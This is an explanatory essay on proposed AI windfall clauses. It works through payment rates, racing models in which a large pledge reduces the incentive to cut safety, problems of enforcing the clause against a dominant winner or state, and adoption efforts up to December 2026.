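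A variant of the running example shows the appeal of signing early. Suppose two states are equally strong today, and each is equally likely to be the one whose chance of winning a war jumps to 0.8 next year. A war now is worth 0.5 × 18 = 9 to each. If they wait, the stronger state will have 14.4 next year and the weaker one 5.6, so each expects 10. Together with half of this year's income, waiting is worth 0.5 + 0.95 × 10 = 10 to each, so neither has a reason to attack or needs to be paid not to.

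This lasts only while it is unclear which state will rise. Once one state thinks the other has more than about a 68 percent chance of rising, even giving it all of this year's income would not stop it from attacking.

While the odds are still even, the two states could agree that the winner will transfer 4.4 to the loser, leaving each with 10. Each state would get 10 on average even without the agreement, so a state that fears ending up with 5.6 more than it wants 14.4 is better off signing. A year later, however, the winner would have to hand over 4.4 that it could keep by force.

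### The Windfall Clause

In the best-known proposal, *The Windfall Clause*, O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020) suggest that AI companies sign a contract to give away part of any profits so large that only a historic breakthrough could explain them. They measure pre-tax profits against gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year, so the threshold rises as the world gets richer. As a rough guide, they count yearly profits of at least 1 percent of gross world product as a windfall.

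The rates work like income tax brackets. World product is now about $110 trillion a year, so a company whose profits equalled 2 percent of it would earn $2.2 trillion. It would owe the following, on the rates that O'Keefe and colleagues use as an illustration:

| Part of the company's profits | Rate | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| First $110 billion (up to 0.1 percent of world product) | 0 | 0 |
| Next $990 billion (0.1 to 1 percent) | 1 percent | $9.9 billion |
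| Last $1.1 trillion (1 to 2 percent) | 20 percent | $220 billion |
| Total | about 10 percent | $229.9 billion |

The rate would be 50 percent on profits above 10 percent of world product. A company would need profits of about $4.2 trillion to owe $628 billion in one year, the payment in the running example. When O'Keefe and colleagues wrote, they found only one company, the oil producer Saudi Aramco, that earned enough to owe anything.

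The small payments at the lower rate have a legal purpose. A company that has been paying 1 percent for years would find it hard to argue later that it never meant to be bound by the contract.

The clause is cheap to sign because a windfall is unlikely and far away. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a company with a 1 percent chance of earning $5 trillion a year by 2060. If it did, it would owe $488 billion a year. Discounted at 10 percent a year, the promise costs the company about $650 million today. The largest corporate donor of 2015 gave about $414 million in cash that year, in the same dollars.

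Signing early also answers shareholders who might object that directors have no right to give away so much. Courts in Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, judge a decision by what the directors could reasonably expect when they made it. O'Keefe and colleagues compare the clause to the stock options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, which later brought a gain of $5.3 billion. Shareholders would have about three years from the signing to sue, so it would probably be too late by the time the money was due.

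The organisation that distributes the money would be the other party to the contract, so it could sue a company that did not pay. American courts have traditionally enforced promises to charities, even when the giver gets nothing in return. A company might try to avoid paying by moving its profits to a subsidiary or selling its AI to a firm that hadn't signed. The contract could cover every company in the group, and the money from a sale would count as profit.

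A rival government might still receive little of the money. O'Keefe and colleagues sketch several distribution schemes, including a trust that benefits everyone alive equally. If that trust paid out the $229.9 billion, a country with a sixth of the world's people would get about $38 billion, but the money would go to its citizens rather than to the officials who decide whether to attack.

### Why a bigger prize makes a race more dangerous

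O'Keefe and colleagues mainly wanted a windfall clause to spread wealth. Later work used the model from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) and found that such a clause might also make AI development safer.

In that model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's speed is its capability minus its safety level, and the fastest team wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.4, there is a 40 percent chance that all goes well; otherwise, a disaster ruins everyone.

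In the model, a team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. How much it values a rival's success depends on its enmity. With an enmity of 0.5, it values a rival's success at 0.5, and with an enmity of 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose everyone knows that the leading team is 0.2 more capable than the next, and enmity is 0.5. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6, the second team can overtake it by dropping just below 0.4. Winning at that level is worth nearly 0.4 to the second team and losing is worth 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, so it overtakes. If the leader chooses 0.4, the second team would have to drop below 0.2 to win. Winning would then be worth less than 0.2 and losing is worth 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, so it stays behind. The leader therefore settles at 0.4.

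In general, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.2, it chooses a safety level of 0.2 if enmity is 1, and full safety if enmity is 0.2 or less. Teams give up more safety when they would lose more by coming second.

When all the teams know one another's capabilities, adding more teams makes a disaster more likely, because the gap between the top two tends to shrink. Knowing those capabilities also increases the danger. For example, with two teams, capabilities between 0 and 2 and an enmity of 0.5, the teams choose full safety if they know nobody's capabilities, including their own. If they know everyone's, the average chance of a disaster is 23 percent.

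### What a clause does to the race

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds a pledge to this model, under which the winner gives an agreed share of the prize to good causes. The firms value donated money less than money they keep, but a losing firm prefers the donation to its competitor keeping everything. The pledge therefore narrows the gap between winning and losing, which has the same effect as lower enmity.

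The clause takes effect only if every firm signs, so no firm has to worry about being the only one bound. Economists call this an assurance contract. The model also assumes that firms can divide the prize freely, that a disaster would hurt them all equally, and that the winner pays.

Firms sign an early clause before they know their capabilities, which everyone then learns before the race starts. The table applies the model's formulas to the two-firm race above, assuming a firm values a donated dollar at 70 cents.

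| Share of the prize pledged | Chance of disaster | Each firm's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23 percent | 0.58 |
| 10 percent | 21 percent | 0.59 |
| 50 percent | 14 percent | 0.62 |
| All | 0 | 0.70 |

If the firms pledge the whole prize, winning and losing are worth the same, so nobody gains by cutting safety. Each firm gives up the prize but also escapes the danger of a disaster, and expects to be better off on balance.

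The result holds as long as the firms value a donated dollar at 58 cents or more. With five firms, the chance of a disaster without a clause rises to 45 percent, and the firms would sign even if they valued a donated dollar at only 33 cents, less than the 50 cents at which they value a dollar won by a competitor.

However, only a very large pledge has much effect. The 10 percent row is close to what a company earning 2 percent of world product would pay on the illustrative rates, and those rates would take just under half at most. The model also treats capability as fixed, so it leaves out the possibility that a company pledging everything would invest less or fail to attract investors.

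The effect has the same direction in other models. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), an equal split of the gains removes the incentive to deploy AGI before it is safe. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) simulates three AI companies and attributes between 39 and more than 90 percent of the gap between racing and coordination to the contest for first place, depending on the order in which it removes the causes of the gap. The safety accord of September 2026 does not address that contest, because its commitments concern safety controls, not speed.

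### When a leader appears

A promise that every firm found attractive at the start may appeal less to the firm that takes the lead. Bova and colleagues examine this by comparing the early clause with one that firms negotiate after they know everyone's capabilities.

If one firm turns out to have a lead of 0.2, then without a clause it would choose a safety level of 0.4 and expect a payoff of 0.40. Under the early clause, with everything pledged, it expects 0.70. But a pledge of 68 percent would now be enough to secure full safety, and would give the leader 0.80. The leader therefore wants to weaken the clause, though it would much rather keep the original than have none.

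Bova and colleagues conclude that firms rarely wish to withdraw once they know their positions, so an early clause is credible. Their formulas support this only for close races. A firm with a lead of 0.5 or more can be fully safe without any clause and still expect the whole prize, worth 1, instead of the 0.70 it would expect with one. In the example, the leader would do better without the clause when its lead exceeds 0.35, which happens in about two thirds of two-firm races and 38 percent of five-firm races. In a much more dangerous race, with five firms, an enmity of 1 and capabilities between 0 and 1, the leader would do better without the clause only about once in 400 races.

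Knowing one another's capabilities therefore makes the clause more secure if the firms are close and less secure if one is well ahead. The extreme case is a leader with a decisive strategic advantage.

The comparison also ends when someone wins the race. During the race, the leader has a reason to keep the clause, because it stops others from cutting safety to catch up. Once the winner has built its AI safely, that benefit is gone. Keeping the whole prize is then worth 1 to the winner and paying is worth 0.70, however close the race was. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a winner might gain the power to disrupt legal proceedings, and they leave enforcement to the designers of the clause.

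### Companies have a court above them

A company that has won the AI race is still subject to the courts of its country. But O'Keefe and colleagues worry that it would also be one of the most powerful organisations in the world, and could outspend its opponents in court or bribe or threaten judges and lawmakers. They suggest choosing courts with a wide reach, making the company pay the other side's lawyers, and giving the distributors access to any AI that would help the company win the case.

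Even a functioning court may do little to enforce the clause. *England & Wales & Windfalls*, a legal analysis of the clause under English law, warns that damages for breach would probably be too low and that courts might often be unable to order the company to carry out the contract, which could make the agreement "practically unenforceable".

The parties can also change a contract before it matters. Some terms of Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI depended on whether OpenAI had reached AGI. In February 2026 the companies said these terms were unchanged, but in April they announced that OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would run until 2030 whatever its technology achieved, up to a total limit. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, takes this to mean that the AGI clause no longer applies. A distributor might similarly agree to waive a windfall payment in return for a smaller,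 immediate benefit, unless the contract forbade it.

OpenAI is a closer parallel. O'Keefe and colleagues counted it as a precedent because in 2019 it limited its first investors' returns to 100 times what they had put in, with the rest going to its nonprofit parent. In October 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, OpenAI replaced the limit with ordinary shares, of which the nonprofit received about a quarter. The officials had enough power to get something for the nonprofit, but OpenAI dropped its promise about extreme profits before it had made any.

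### States do not

If governments signed a windfall agreement, no court could make the winner pay. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* describes the windfall clause as a treaty that redistributes the gains after somebody has won. The winner has least to fear from breaking the treaty at that point. Signing early therefore makes the promise easier to obtain but does not increase the penalty for breaking it.

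A clause signed only by companies has the same weakness if a foreign government is relying on it, because the leader's government could take the money first. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that a private contract cannot override taxes. They tentatively suggest that a suitable tax should replace the company's obligation, and that an independent body should decide which taxes qualify so that a poorly designed national tax doesn't replace a global clause. But a dominant government could ignore the independent body or nationalise the company.

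Governments may also be running out of time to sign such an agreement. O'Keefe and colleagues warn that a company with a clear prospect of a windfall is less likely to sign, and the same reasoning applies to states. Many current proposals already treat the United States as the leader and China as the rival. If both governments agree, the United States would be giving up part of a windfall it expects to have.

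### Handing over assets at signing

An agreement would be stronger if the parties backed it with assets while each still thought it might lose. In the example of two equal states, the winner would gain 4.4 times the annual disputed income by breaking its promise next year. A bond of 4.18 times that income, posted today, would grow enough to cover the gain. Both states would have to post a bond because nobody knows yet who will win, and the loser would get its bond back. If the disputed income were $100 billion a year, each state would deposit $418 billion.

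Such deposits would be politically easier than a payment to a rival, because both sides would make them and neither would seem to be paying tribute. But they would be as hard to keep out of the winner's reach as any other bond.

For companies, O'Keefe and colleagues describe a cheaper instrument, a contingent convertible bond. The company would give the bond to a nonprofit at signing, and the nonprofit could exchange it for shares only if the company made windfall profits. The nonprofit would already own the bond when the profits came, instead of having to ask for a share of them. A rival state that held such bonds would face the same risks of tax, dilution and confiscation as any other foreign shareholder.

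Such assets are cheapest to give away before success looks likely. Investors valued OpenAI at $157 billion in October 2024 and at $1.25 trillion in its latest funding round, so the cost of giving away 5 percent of the company has risen from about $8 billion to more than $60 billion in two years.

### Adoption so far

As of early December 2026, no AI company or government is known to have adopted a windfall clause. The OpenAI Foundation's *Economic Futures in the Age of AI*, published in May, lists "windfall or excess-returns mechanisms" among the ideas worth studying and testing. Anthropic's proposed public benefit fund comes closest to a windfall clause, but it lets the company's board decide on any increase.

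Governments have been more interested in funds that would hold shares in AI companies for their own citizens. Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders' New AI Bill Would Pay Americans $1,000 a Year* reports that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, has also told officials to study whether giving people a stake in the companies would be practical. Prospect doubts that such funds could meet the need. American workers earned almost $12 trillion in 2024, so replacing even a small fraction of their pay could cost more than an AI boom would bring in.

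Supporters of the clause have updated its numbers. *The Intelligence Dividend* proposes a rate that starts when a company's annual profits reach 0.25 percent of world product, or about $275 billion, and rises to 25 percent for profits above 1 percent of world product. The clause would count all of a company's profits, to avoid arguments over which ones came from AI. A separate small charge on data centres' electricity use would start immediately, so that a fund would exist before any windfall.

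The Windfall Trust, a nonprofit named after the trust O'Keefe and colleagues outlined, began as a project of the Future of Life Institute, which works on the risks of powerful technologies. The project originally aimed to create a fund that belonged to all of humanity, financed by companies that had signed windfall clauses. The organisation now describes itself as a policy accelerator. Its founder and chief executive, Adrian Brown, previously co-founded the Centre for Public Impact, a nonprofit that works with governments.

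The Windfall Trust now works mainly on preparing individual countries for economic disruption. Its *Introducing the Windfall Policy Atlas* presents policies for responding to job losses and concentrated wealth, and the trust hopes to help governments draw up national plans. The global fund remains a subject of research. Yelizarova's *The Missing Institution* argues for a system that would pay people everywhere a dividend from AI wealth.
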